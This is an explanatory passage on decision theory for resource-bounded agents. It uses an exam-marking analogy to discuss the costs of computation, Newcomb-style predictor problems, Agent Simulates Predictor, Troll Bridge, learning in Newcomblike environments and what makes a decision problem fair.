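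A more useful test is whether what she writes depends on what she stands to gain. Suppose she writes the approved method when the working earns 6 of the 10 marks, but would have written the shortcut if the answer had earned all 10. Her script then responds to the marks as we would expect a choice to. She could even deliberate in the script, first working out that the approved method is worth 8.4 marks and the shortcut 3.8, and then carrying out the approved method.

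If choosing requires weighing alternatives beforehand, the student chooses her later lines but not her first. She then does not choose the whole script in advance, so step 1 of the argument is false for her. If responding to the marks is enough for choice, she does choose the whole script, but without earlier reasoning, so step 2 is false. Either way, the argument does not apply to an agent with no private stage.

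Such an agent does incur a penalty for thinking. Suppose the student would toss a coin to pick a method if she didn't compare them. She would then average (8.4 + 3.8) / 2 = 6.1 marks, so comparing them gains her 2.3 marks. If the examiner deducts half a mark for every line of comparison, she should compare them if it takes four lines, but not if it takes five.

### Choosing a machine and paying for its work

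Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, developed a decision theory in which thinking has a price. Their agent does not choose an act directly. It chooses a Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a computer that can represent any algorithm, and the machine then produces the act. They write *M* for the machine, *t* for the input it receives (the agent's "type") and *s* for the state of the world. O(*M*, *s*, *t*) is the machine's output. C(*M*, *s*, *t*) is its complexity, a number that can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, the size of the machine, or even how hard it is to think of the algorithm. The agent picks the machine with the highest expected utility:

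Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*, O(*M*, *s*, *t*), C(*M*, *s*, *t*)), summed over all *s* and *t*

An exam mark *G*(*w*, *a*) depends on what the student writes, whereas the utility *u* depends on the computation the machine performs. A student who copied her neighbour's multiplication would get the same *G* as the neighbour, but her computation would have a different complexity. In this model, the agent can't reduce the penalty for a slow computation by writing up a neater one afterwards.

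Halpern and Pass give the example of an agent who must say whether a number is prime. A right answer pays $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. Suppose that thinking costs *k* dollars and gives the agent a probability *p* of being right, and that passing straight away takes no thought. Answering is then worth

1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) − *k* = 2,000*p* − 1,000 − *k*

This is more than $1 when *p* is greater than (1,001 + *k*)/2,000. If thinking is free, the agent should answer if it is more than 50.05% likely to be right. If thinking costs $100, the threshold is 55.05%, and if it costs $500, the threshold is 75.05%. If thinking costs $999 or more, answering is no better than passing, even if the agent is certain to be right.

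These thresholds apply before the agent starts to think. Once it has spent the *k* dollars, it can't get them back by passing, so it should answer if its chance of being right is above 50.05%, whatever *k* is.

The agent can also choose a machine that sometimes answers and sometimes passes. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) mentions a "quick-and-dirty" algorithm that is usually right, combined with a rule to pass if it takes too long. Suppose a quick test costs $100, gives a certain answer for a fraction *x* of the numbers, and leaves the agent to pass on the rest. Using the test is worth 1,000*x* + (1 − *x*) − 100 dollars, which is better than passing on everything when *x* is above about 10%.

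Sometimes the best machine does hardly any work. Only about 4% of the numbers below 2<sup>40</sup> are prime, so if each is equally likely to come up, a machine that always outputs "not prime" earns about $925 on average without reading the number. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the same machine earns nothing on average, and passing is better.

Grading an agent's whole output required no new decision theory, but some standard results fail when computation reduces utility. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider a game of rock-paper-scissors in which making a fixed move reduces a player's utility by 1 and choosing at random reduces it by 2. In the ordinary game, both players choosing at random is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. With the reductions, a player who chooses at random would do better to make the fixed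 move that does best against the opponent. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them will want to switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

### What the agent must already know

The model has to include what the agent knows when it chooses a machine. If the agent has already seen the number, the best machine either prints "prime" and stops or prints "not prime" and stops, since both take very little computation. But the agent doesn't know which of the two to use, so recommending the right one would help it no more than advising the student to write the correct script.

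*Algorithmic Rationality* gives an example in which an agent chooses a machine that either says whether a number is prime or plays safe. The best choice depends on whether the agent has seen the number. A right answer scores 2, a wrong one −1,000 and playing safe 1. Any machine that runs for 2 units of time or more loses 2 points, and testing any of the possible numbers takes longer than that. An agent who chooses before seeing the number should always play safe, because even a perfect test leaves it with 2 − 2 = 0. For any particular number, though, the best machine prints the right answer without computing anything. Halpern and Pass note that this assumes an agent who chooses after seeing the number has enough experience to know whether that number is prime.

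Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an agent will also not know how long a machine will take on a given input. They therefore let the state *s* determine whether the number is prime, what the machine will output and how long it will run. These are mathematical facts, so some of the states are impossible, such as one in which 15 is prime. The agent needs such states to represent its own ignorance.

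In the formal version of the example, a right answer is worth 10 and a pass is worth 1, and the agent loses 10 if the machine takes more than 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) steps. Suppose the agent is sure that a machine will give the right answer, but only two-thirds confident that it will finish within the limit. Using the machine has an expected value of 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (10 − 10), or about 6.7, so the agent should use it. Using such a machine is better than passing whenever its chance of finishing in time is above 10%.

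The agent still has to get the figure of two-thirds from somewhere. In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Pass concede that calculating such probabilities involves computation, and suggest letting the machines calculate them. But the agent would then have to choose among those machines. *Algorithmic Rationality* states that the computation needed to work out which machine is best is not counted against the players. Halpern and Pass assume that the players already know which is best, through experiment or theoretical analysis. They do allow a machine's complexity to include the computation spent searching for it, but comparing the totals is still not counted.

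The regress of planning stops in this model because Halpern and Pass count the thinking inside the machine against the agent, but not the thinking that goes into choosing the machine. In effect, the agent makes that one choice on scratch paper that isn't graded. This simplification is reasonable for a student who has practised both methods all year and knows how often each one works for her, but less so for a student who has never seen this kind of question, because she may find choosing a method the hardest part.

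Choosing a machine also commits the agent to a course of thinking. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), which builds on the same model, points out that a player's machine is computing during the game even if the player makes only one move. What the player knows at each stage depends on which machine the player chose. Similarly, a student who chooses a method before the exam has already determined much of what she will know when she writes the last line.

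### The value of further thought

Well before Halpern and Pass, researchers were studying what an agent loses by thinking. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper first presented in 1987, divided the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is what the agent gains from knowing more about the problem. The inference-related value is the loss caused by the computing itself, such as the harm done when a doctor waits for a program's recommendation. For the student with scratch paper, the object-related value of running the shortcut is 1.4 marks, and the inference-related value is whatever she loses by spending time on it. Horvitz allowed that the two parts may depend on each other, in which case the agent can't simply subtract one from the other.

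Horvitz concluded that under time pressure a rough approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. According to Halpern and Pass, Horvitz credited I. J. Good as the first, in 1952, to include the resources used by computation in a theory of rationality. Good had already observed that a worse method may sometimes be preferable.

*Selecting Computations* (2012) distinguishes the object-level decision about what to do from the metalevel decision about which computations to carry out first. According to the paper, Matheson first treated the metalevel decision as a decision problem in 1968, borrowing from Howard's work on the value of information. Russell and Wefald later developed the idea and applied it to a program that played Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their theory, in which the agent seeks the computation with the highest "value of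 computation", which is how much the computation improves the resulting decision, minus a penalty for carrying it out. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts on its current beliefs.

The ordinary value of information does not capture this. Halpern and Pass describe a safe containing a secret worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination is a string of 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2<sup>20</sup> combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so its expected gain is about 95 cents. If someone tells it the first 20 digits, it has time to try all the remaining combinations and is sure to get the secret. Yet those digits give it no information about the secret itself, so by the usual calculation they are worth nothing. The student's scratch paper is valuable for a similar reason. The product of 17 and 24 already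 follows from what she knows about arithmetic, and she would not need the paper if she could see every consequence of her knowledge at once.

Even with a good definition of the value of computation, an agent can stop thinking too early. Halpern and Pass describe an agent who must guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and can read signals about it, losing some utility for each one. If each signal is right 80% of the time, reading one gives the agent an 80% chance of guessing correctly. A second doesn't improve this, because if the two disagree, the agent is back to an even chance. But going by the majority of three raises it to 89.6%. If a correct guess is worth 1 unit of utility, reading two more signals is worthwhile when the loss for each is less than 0.048. An agent who considers only the next signal will still stop after the first, just as a student who judged the shortcut by its first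 line would never use it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) warns of this danger, since it may take many rounds of thinking to produce any significant benefit.

But looking further ahead takes more computation, so the regress returns. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* finds that for a standard class of planning problems, deciding how to think is only polynomially harder than solving the problem itself. That is a mild increase by the standards of complexity theory but still impractical, so the paper's algorithms estimate the value of computation instead. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that even some simple versions of the problem are computationally hard, such as dividing a limited amount of thinking time among several tasks. It suggests future research on "meta-metareasoning" to control the metareasoning.

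Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, discuss Good's proposal that an agent should maximise expected utility after accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. They object that selecting the best deliberation may itself take an extremely large amount of computation. They favour bounded optimality, which assesses the agent's whole program. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The agent doesn't have to select this program. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, remark that this moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. A student who follows a method her teacher chose is in a similar position, since the teacher had to compare the methods.

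Oesterheld and colleagues also argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. Instead, they ask that an agent facing many decisions learn which recommendations to trust. Roughly, the agent considers a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. If a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the actual rewards fall short of those promised.

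A student could treat "find the answer by the shortcut, then write approved working" as one of these hypotheses, with a promise of 9.8 marks. She would follow it in some of her exams and trust it only if her marks supported it. She would not need to calculate the value of planning, or plan how to calculate it. But Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems hold only in the limit of indefinitely many decisions, so they guarantee her nothing in her first exam.

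## Prizes that depend on a prediction of the script

In the exams so far, the examiner read something before giving the student any marks. Now suppose that a predictor settles a prize before the exam starts. The exam asks whether a certain theorem is true and requires a proof. The student knows that the answer is "yes" and knows a proof, but writing it out is tedious, and leaving it out saves her effort worth $1,000. The predictor has paid $1,000,000 into an account for her if the forecast was that her script would contain the proof, and nothing otherwise. Such forecasts are right 99% of the time, both for students who write the proof and for students who leave it out. Nothing else about the script affects what she gets. (This exam and its variations are illustrations too.)

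The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with writing the proof in place of taking one box, so the earlier calculations apply. EDT recommends writing the proof, because its expected value is $990,000 if the agent writes it and $11,000 if the agent leaves it out. CDT recommends leaving it out, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was.

FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor made the forecast. If the predictor modelled the student's way of deciding, she should write the proof, because a different output from her procedure would have meant a different forecast. The model doesn't have to be a perfect copy or a computer simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares also count a mental picture or a page of notes, and hold that errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it. But suppose the predictor knew only which of two equally large schools she attended, and that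 99% of the pupils at one write out their proofs and 99% at the other don't. Nothing in that forecast depends on her procedure, so FDT recommends leaving the proof out. EDT recommends the same if she knows the forecast was based on her school, since her script then gives her no further evidence about the account. If she doesn't know what the forecast was based on, writing the proof is still good news about the account, so EDT recommends writing it.

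### The forecast or the longer script

In this exam, unlike in an answer-only test, the proof counts and the prize depends on a prediction. We can change one of these features at a time to see which makes the theories disagree.

Suppose first that the prize still depends on the proof, but not on a forecast. An examiner reads the script afterwards and pays $1,000,000 if she judges that it contains a proof. Her judgment is wrong in 1% of cases. Writing the proof is again worth $990,000 and leaving it out $11,000, but CDT now gives these figures too, because the script causes the payment. All three theories therefore recommend writing the proof.

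If the prize still depends on a prediction but the script is a single phrase, "one box" or "both boxes", the result is Newcomb's problem, and the theories disagree as before. Their disagreement therefore comes from the prediction, whatever the script's length. A long script does not make the predictor's task much harder, since the predictor only has to foresee whether the script will contain a proof, not how it will be worded.

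In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) trace the disagreement to a logical link between the act and the forecast, which CDT's causal diagram leaves out. They say such a link can arise whenever another party acts on knowledge of how the agent decides, and that people often wrongly think these cases require a perfect predictor. Their example is an agent whose programmers can foresee with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If the exam's predictor were that accurate, EDT would compare expected prizes of $900,000 and $101,000.

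### How a causal decision theorist might end up writing the proof

A student who follows CDT can commit herself to writing the proof if she hears about the exam early enough. Before the predictor makes the forecast, she could sign a contract to pay a friend $2,000 if she leaves the proof out. Omitting it would then leave her $1,000 worse off, and a predictor who knows about the contract will expect her to write it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would be eager to bind itself this way before Newcomb's predictor acts, but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke in the lesion story, because doing so wouldn't prevent cancer.

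The contract helps only if the student signs it before the forecast is made. If the predictor had based its forecast on her DNA at birth, nothing she signed afterwards would help. Schwarz also doubts that a fully bound agent decides anything when the time comes. It carries out its earlier plan blindly, so it one-boxes without deciding to. The student with the contract still makes a choice, although the contract has changed her payoffs.

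Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study another way to justify writing the proof, which works even after the forecast. If the predictor works by simulating the student, the simulated student has the same thoughts as the real one, so the student can't be sure which she is. If she is the simulated one, writing the proof causes the predictor to pay $1,000,000 into the account. If she is the real one, writing it only loses her $1,000. Provided that the simulated student cares about the real one's money, a 50% chance of each makes writing better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and any chance of being simulated above about 0.1% would be enough to make writing the better choice.

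The chance that the agent is being simulated is harder to determine when the predictor is less accurate. Cooper and colleagues consider a 75% accurate predictor who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills or empties the account at random, and on tails, the predictor simulates the agent and goes by the result. If heads and tails are equally likely and tails is split evenly between the real agent and the simulated one, the chance of being simulated is 1/4. If the three positions the agent might be in are equally likely, it is 1/3. Philosophers disagree about which is right, but writing the proof is better either way, by $249,250 with the first probability and by about $332,667 with the second.

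Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach can make CDT compatible with the policy that looks best beforehand in a wide range of problems. The proofs require the predictor's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's probabilities of acting, and some require it to vary smoothly. If it can jump, then in some problems no reasonable account of where the agent might be always gives this result. The behaviour jumps, for example, if the predictor pays in full when the chance of a proof is at least 95% and nothing when it is lower. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that a student should perhaps think she might be a forecast that isn't a simulation, if it is certain to match what she does. If the forecaster goes by her school instead, there is no simulation or matching forecast that she might be.

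### What the predictor forecasts

The predictor could forecast less than the script or more. The table assumes 99% accuracy and a predictor who models the student's procedure.

| The prize depends on a forecast of | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Either answer, no proof | "Yes", no proof | "Yes", no proof |
| The script | No proof | Proof | Proof |
| The script and the scratch work | No proof, no derivation | Proof and derivation | Proof, and a derivation if that is hers to choose |

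According to CDT, the student can't influence the prize in any of these cases, only how much effort she spends. If the predictor forecasts only the answer, CDT gives her no reason to prefer "yes" to "no", assuming that both take equal effort and earn nothing else. EDT recommends answering "yes" without a proof, because "yes" is evidence that the account is full, and adding a proof would take effort without providing further evidence. FDT recommends the same, because it treats the forecast as depending on the answer her procedure gives.

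In the third case, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she will derive the proof on her scratch paper and then write it in the script. Copying the proof from memory instead would save her effort worth another $1,000. EDT values both deriving the proof and writing it in the script at $990,000, doing only one of these at $11,000, and doing neither at $12,000.

However, she does the scratch work first and can see what she has done. If she has already skipped the derivation, the account is 99% likely to be empty. Writing out the proof wouldn't make the account any more likely to be full, so she should now leave the proof out under EDT as well as CDT. A UDT student would choose a plan for both stages before starting, and the best plan is to derive the proof and then write it out.

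FDT is harder to apply if the scratch work consists of thoughts in the student's head, including the thoughts she uses to decide what to write. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent asks what would happen if its present decision process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if it used a different process. But a predictor who rewards a particular train of thought is rewarding the process, and another student could reach the same conclusion without that train of thought. Schwarz wonders why the agent should have to suppose something mathematically false about its own procedure, when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option, which is at least possible. The student could likewise suppose that she is the kind of person who derives her proofs, but she might then be imagining someone who doesn't follow FDT.

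### Agent Simulates Predictor

Unseen reasoning can matter even when the predictor forecasts only the script. The best-known example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In the exam version, the predictor can't simulate the student in detail but understands in general terms how she decides. The student follows UDT and has enough time and scratch paper to run the predictor's whole forecasting program.

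1. She runs the program and learns what the forecast was.
2. From then on, she treats the forecast as settled. Whatever she imagines writing, the probability of that forecast stays at 1.
3. With the forecast settled, leaving the proof out is $1,000 better whether the account is full or empty, so she leaves it out.
4. The predictor can't follow her simulation line by line, but can go through the first three steps in general terms, as we have just done, and concludes that she will leave the proof out.
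5. The predictor therefore pays nothing into the account. Her simulation correctly shows that it is empty, and she leaves with $1,000.

A student who couldn't run the program would still have thought the forecast depended on her decision. She would have written the proof and received $1,000,000. So the extra computing power loses our student $999,000.

A UDT agent fails here, which is surprising because it pays up in Counterfactual Mugging even after seeing the coin. The difference is that the student learns the forecast by calculating it, not by observing it. A version of UDT that ignores observations but still uses every result it has calculated treats the forecast much as CDT does.

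The argument also works when both parties search for mathematical proofs. In one formal version, the predictor uses the strong axioms of standard set theory but can search only short proofs, while the agent uses the weaker axioms of arithmetic but can search far longer ones. The agent looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds one. If the opaque box is full, the agent can prove this by reproducing the predictor's search, and so proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that too, and the best result it can then prove is $1,000 for taking both. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The predictor has a short proof of this, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

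If we swap the axioms and the search lengths, the agent does well. It cannot reproduce the predictor's search, but its stronger axioms let it prove that the predictor will be right about it. The agent therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, finds no proof that anything leads to $1,001,000, and takes one box. The predictor can check the agent's short search, so it fills the box. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes a range of such pairings between stronger axioms and stronger powers of deduction, some of which use an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program halts.

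In the formal version, the losing agent may be right to take both boxes. Its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. This defence is less convincing for the student in the exam. She leaves out the proof because she knows the forecast, not because she doubts it, and she may have excellent evidence that the predictor is reliable.

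Greater predictive power can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the UDT player is a powerful predictor writes 9. The UDT player foresees the 9 and writes 1, because $1 is the most it can still get. The human wins $9 without being able to predict the opponent in any detail. (Two humans who both tried this would get nothing.)

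### Why the unseen reasoning matters

The exam's prize rule refers only to the proof. It contains no penalty for running the forecasting program, and the predictor isn't trying to reward any particular way of thinking. But a predictor with limited computing power has to work out what the student will write, and some ways of thinking are easier to predict than others.

Suppose the predictor pays only after it has shown, within a fixed amount of computation, that the script will contain the proof. Three students might then fare as follows.

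| Before writing, the student | Script | She gets |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to write the proof whatever the forecast was | Proof | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the forecasting program and leaves the proof out whatever it shows | No proof | $1,000 |
| Follows a long private calculation that happens to end in "write the proof" | Proof | $0 |

The first and third students hand in identical scripts, but the predictor can foresee only the first student's. If the predictor read the scripts afterwards, both would get the million. The first student could even run the forecasting program out of curiosity and still get the million, as long as the predictor could tell that the result wouldn't affect what she wrote.

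A fourth student might run the program and do the opposite of whatever it forecasts. No predictor she can simulate could be right about her, so a predictor with less computing power than she has can be reliable only about students who don't do this. The student in Drescher's problem, by contrast, is easy to predict, and she loses the million because the predictor correctly expects her to leave the proof out.

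### Deciding before the calculation is finished

The usual remedy is for the student to decide before she learns the forecast. abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, turns this into an algorithm. The agent uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what other programs will do, and improves them as it runs. After running the inductor briefly, the agent chooses a policy for using the inductor's later results. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy. A student in an exam could similarly spend the first minute choosing the rule "write the proof, whatever I find out" and the remaining hour on the paper.

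This works in Agent Simulates Predictor if the first stage is short enough. The student doesn't yet know the forecast, so she can still see that students who choose to write the proof tend to find the account full. The predictor has enough computing power to reproduce a one-minute choice. If the predictor pays in full whenever the probability of a proof is at least 95%, the best policy is to write the proof with a probability just above 95%, which is worth about $1,000,050. If the prize is proportional to the probability, she should always write the proof, since lowering the probability by one percentage point costs her $10,000 and saves only $10.

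However, someone has to choose the length of the first stage. The student learns the forecast before choosing her policy if the stage is too long, and chooses while her beliefs are still poor if it is too short. abramdemski has no principled way to set the length and calls the method a dirty trick. Martín Soto argues in a comment on the post that no general solution is possible, because nobody can know which information to ignore unless they have already thought about it or were lucky in their starting beliefs.

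The method also makes the agent slower to reach sensible policies. One suggestion in the post is to make the first stage's length grow as the logarithm of the total running time. With a base-2 logarithm, an agent would have to run for about a million steps in total before its first stage could last 20 steps.

The agent may fail at a puzzle called Troll Bridge even with an early choice. It gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. Every so often it picks a policy at random, to learn about acts it would otherwise never try. If it crosses during one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can prove the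 claim itself. So the agent proves that crossing leads to 0 and stays put, although it could have crossed safely whenever it wasn't experimenting. Shortening the first stage only delays this. The post offers the argument as an unchecked sketch, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubts it in a comment.

The early choice is harder if the calculation is part of what the student must hand in. Suppose she wins nothing unless her script contains a correct run of the forecasting program, followed by the proof if she chooses to include it. If she compares only whole scripts, she can't tell which of them would win anything until she has finished the run, and by then she knows the forecast. She could divide the script in two and commit to including the proof before starting the run. But she would need to know where to divide it, and be confident enough in her later work to rely on a run she hasn't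 done yet.

### Learning from repeated forecasts

A student who sat many such exams could learn from the results instead of reasoning about the predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, those probabilities also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car may do well by driving carefully on randomly chosen days, but once other drivers know that it is always careful, they cut it off more often.

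In the exam, let *p* be the probability that the student writes the proof, and suppose the predictor knows *p* and fills the account with probability *p*. The average rewards are then

- for writing the proof: 1,000,000*p*
- for leaving it out: 1,000,000*p* + 1,000
- for the policy as a whole: 1,000 + 999,000*p*

The best policy is to write the proof every time (*p* = 1), which earns $1,000,000. But for any fixed *p*, leaving the proof out earns $1,000 more than writing it.

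Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the reward for each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every action it uses is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. The proof requires the estimates to become accurate if the policy settles. This happens, for example, if the learner never entirely stops trying any action and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate. With accurate estimates, an action that does worse than another gets a lower estimate, so the learner moves away from it.

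The only ratifiable policy in this exam is never to write the proof. At *p* = 0.5, writing it earns $500,000 on average and leaving it out earns $501,000, so the student has a reason to write it less often. At *p* = 0.1, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. If she settles on a policy, it will be to leave the proof out every time, which earns $1,000. The theorem doesn't apply in this form to a student who stops experimenting. She could settle on writing the proof because she no longer checks what she would earn by leaving it out.

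It matters that this predictor forecasts her probabilities. The predictor at the start of this section forecast what she would actually write, with 99% accuracy. Against that predictor, she would average $990,000 when she wrote the proof and $11,000 when she didn't, so she would learn to write it. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem in this form is an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can make effectively random choices whose probabilities others can read from the source code.

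Ratifiable policies are not always bad, and some problems have several. Suppose two agents with the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, but always choosing *b* earns half as much.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the traveller's policy and waits in one of them. If the reward for choosing a city is 10 times the policy's probability of choosing the other, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest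 never mixes the two evenly, so its policy never converges. Learners that shift their probabilities more gradually often converge in the experiments, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never do.

A learner can avoid these failures by recording the average reward of each whole policy instead of each action. If the student always wrote the proof for one term and never wrote it for the next, she would average $1,000,000 in the first term and $1,000 in the second. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that such learners come to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this would be. With 128 possible scripts, the student would need 128 terms to try each one as a fixed policy, before trying any policy that mixes them.

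## When such a case is a fair test of a decision procedure

When the predictor is right 99% of the time, students who write the proof average $990,000 and those who leave it out average $11,000. Causal decision theorists don't accept that this counts against leaving it out. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational even when both are transparent, although almost everyone who takes only one gets a million. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) quotes the philosophers Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

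This defence clearly works for some problems. If an examiner gave full marks only to students who chose their answers by alphabetical order, the other students' poor marks wouldn't show that they were bad at choosing. A problem is fair if we can properly use its results to compare decision procedures. The proposed definitions of fairness differ mainly in what they allow a payoff to depend on.

### Paying for a choice and paying for a method

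Yudkowsky's example of an unfair problem is the Alphabetical Box. Box A contains $1,000 and box B contains $2,000. A superintelligence that can watch the agent's thoughts will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks the box whose name comes first in the alphabet, and picks it for that reason. An agent who takes box A to save her daughter has weighed the consequences, so she loses her daughter anyway. An AI that could edit its own code might add an exception for this one choice and save the daughter. The superintelligence has favoured one algorithm, so Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational than weighing consequences.

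Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents on it would reflect badly on an agent's rationality. The agent must do worse systematically, not through bad luck, and must be able to predict this. But an agent can meet both conditions without being irrational. In a variant of the smoking problem, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, and the gum gives some protection. Of the people with the gene, 89% die if they chew gum and 99% if they don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum-chewers with the gene do far worse than gum-avoiders without it, and they know this in advance, but they are right to chew.

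Yudkowsky therefore looks at the rule that sets the payoffs. A problem is *decision-determined* if this rule refers to nothing about the agent except what she decides in the problem, including decisions that someone has predicted. Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* says that it is fair to pay $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y, but unfair to pay $10 to someone who chooses X because it comes first in the alphabet and nothing to someone who chooses it for the money, because this rewards an algorithm for something other than its output or other abstract behaviour.

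To check whether a problem is fair, we have to look at the rule that determines outcomes, not just at past results. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If only people with the first genotype have ever tried B, everyone who made the same choice will have had the same result, even though B's effect depends on genotype. Conversely, a predictor who is right 90% of the time will sometimes pay two one-boxers differently, but the rule is still decision-determined because it gives both the same chance of the million.

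Causal decision theorists can insist on a stricter standard. Yudkowsky calls a problem *action-determined* if its rule refers only to actions the agent has already taken. An ordinary exam is action-determined, but Newcomb's problem isn't. According to Yudkowsky, no agent can systematically beat a CDT agent on action-determined problems, so CDT never loses a fair test if only these problems count as fair.

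One argument for the stricter standard is that the purpose of deciding is to bring about good consequences. Paying people for what a predictor expects them to decide would then exploit a side effect of a mental process, like paying them to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a traveller whose car has broken down in the desert promises to reward a passing driver for taking her home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the reward is $100. A selfish driver who is a good judge of character will rescue her only if he expects her to pay. He is trying to avoid losing $20, not to reward irrationality.

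This shows that people have ordinary reasons to act on forecasts of each other's decisions. It doesn't show that paying the driver afterwards is rational, and Yudkowsky says he hasn't shown CDT to be irrational. He claims only that a CDT agent who expected such problems would wish to decide differently. He also admits that the desert case isn't strictly decision-determined, since how people reason may affect how readily they blush, and the driver may notice the blush.

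### Accurate beliefs and behaviour in the dilemma at hand

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor cares only about whether the agent will take one box. If she scanned an agent's brain and punished him for following CDT, they would agree that she was treating him unfairly.

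The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" also rules out problems that grade agents on what they would do in a different problem. Suppose a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although the agent isn't facing that problem. FDT agents get nothing, but only because they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, if an examiner deducts marks from a student's geometry exam because the student would have used the shortcut in an arithmetic exam, the geometry mark is weak evidence of how the student chose her geometry script.

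The condition on beliefs matters even when marks depend only on the answers. Suppose the examiner tells the student with the shortcut that the working will earn 6 marks and the answer 4, then marks only the answers, out of 10. The student sensibly uses the approved method and averages 6.0. Another student with the same abilities ignores the announcement, uses the shortcut and averages 9.5. The false announcement caused the 3.5-mark gap, so the gap doesn't show that ignoring announcements is a better policy.

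An agent's beliefs can be accurate without being complete. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* starts from problems in which the agent knows everything about the set-up in advance, including whether anyone might simulate her. Once the problem begins, she may not know whether she is the original or the simulation, but she can still assign sensible probabilities to each. Others in these problems may simulate her actions but cannot access information about her decision theory.

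### Extensional problems

Provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about themselves, allows a more exact definition. Let *a* be a list of formulas that state which action an agent takes, and let *P*(*a*) be a list of formulas that state which outcome the agent gets in problem *P*. In each list, exactly one formula is true. The problem is *extensional* if, for any two agents *a* and *b*,

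(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*))

A problem is *provably* extensional if the logic can prove that any two agents that take the same action in it get the same outcome.

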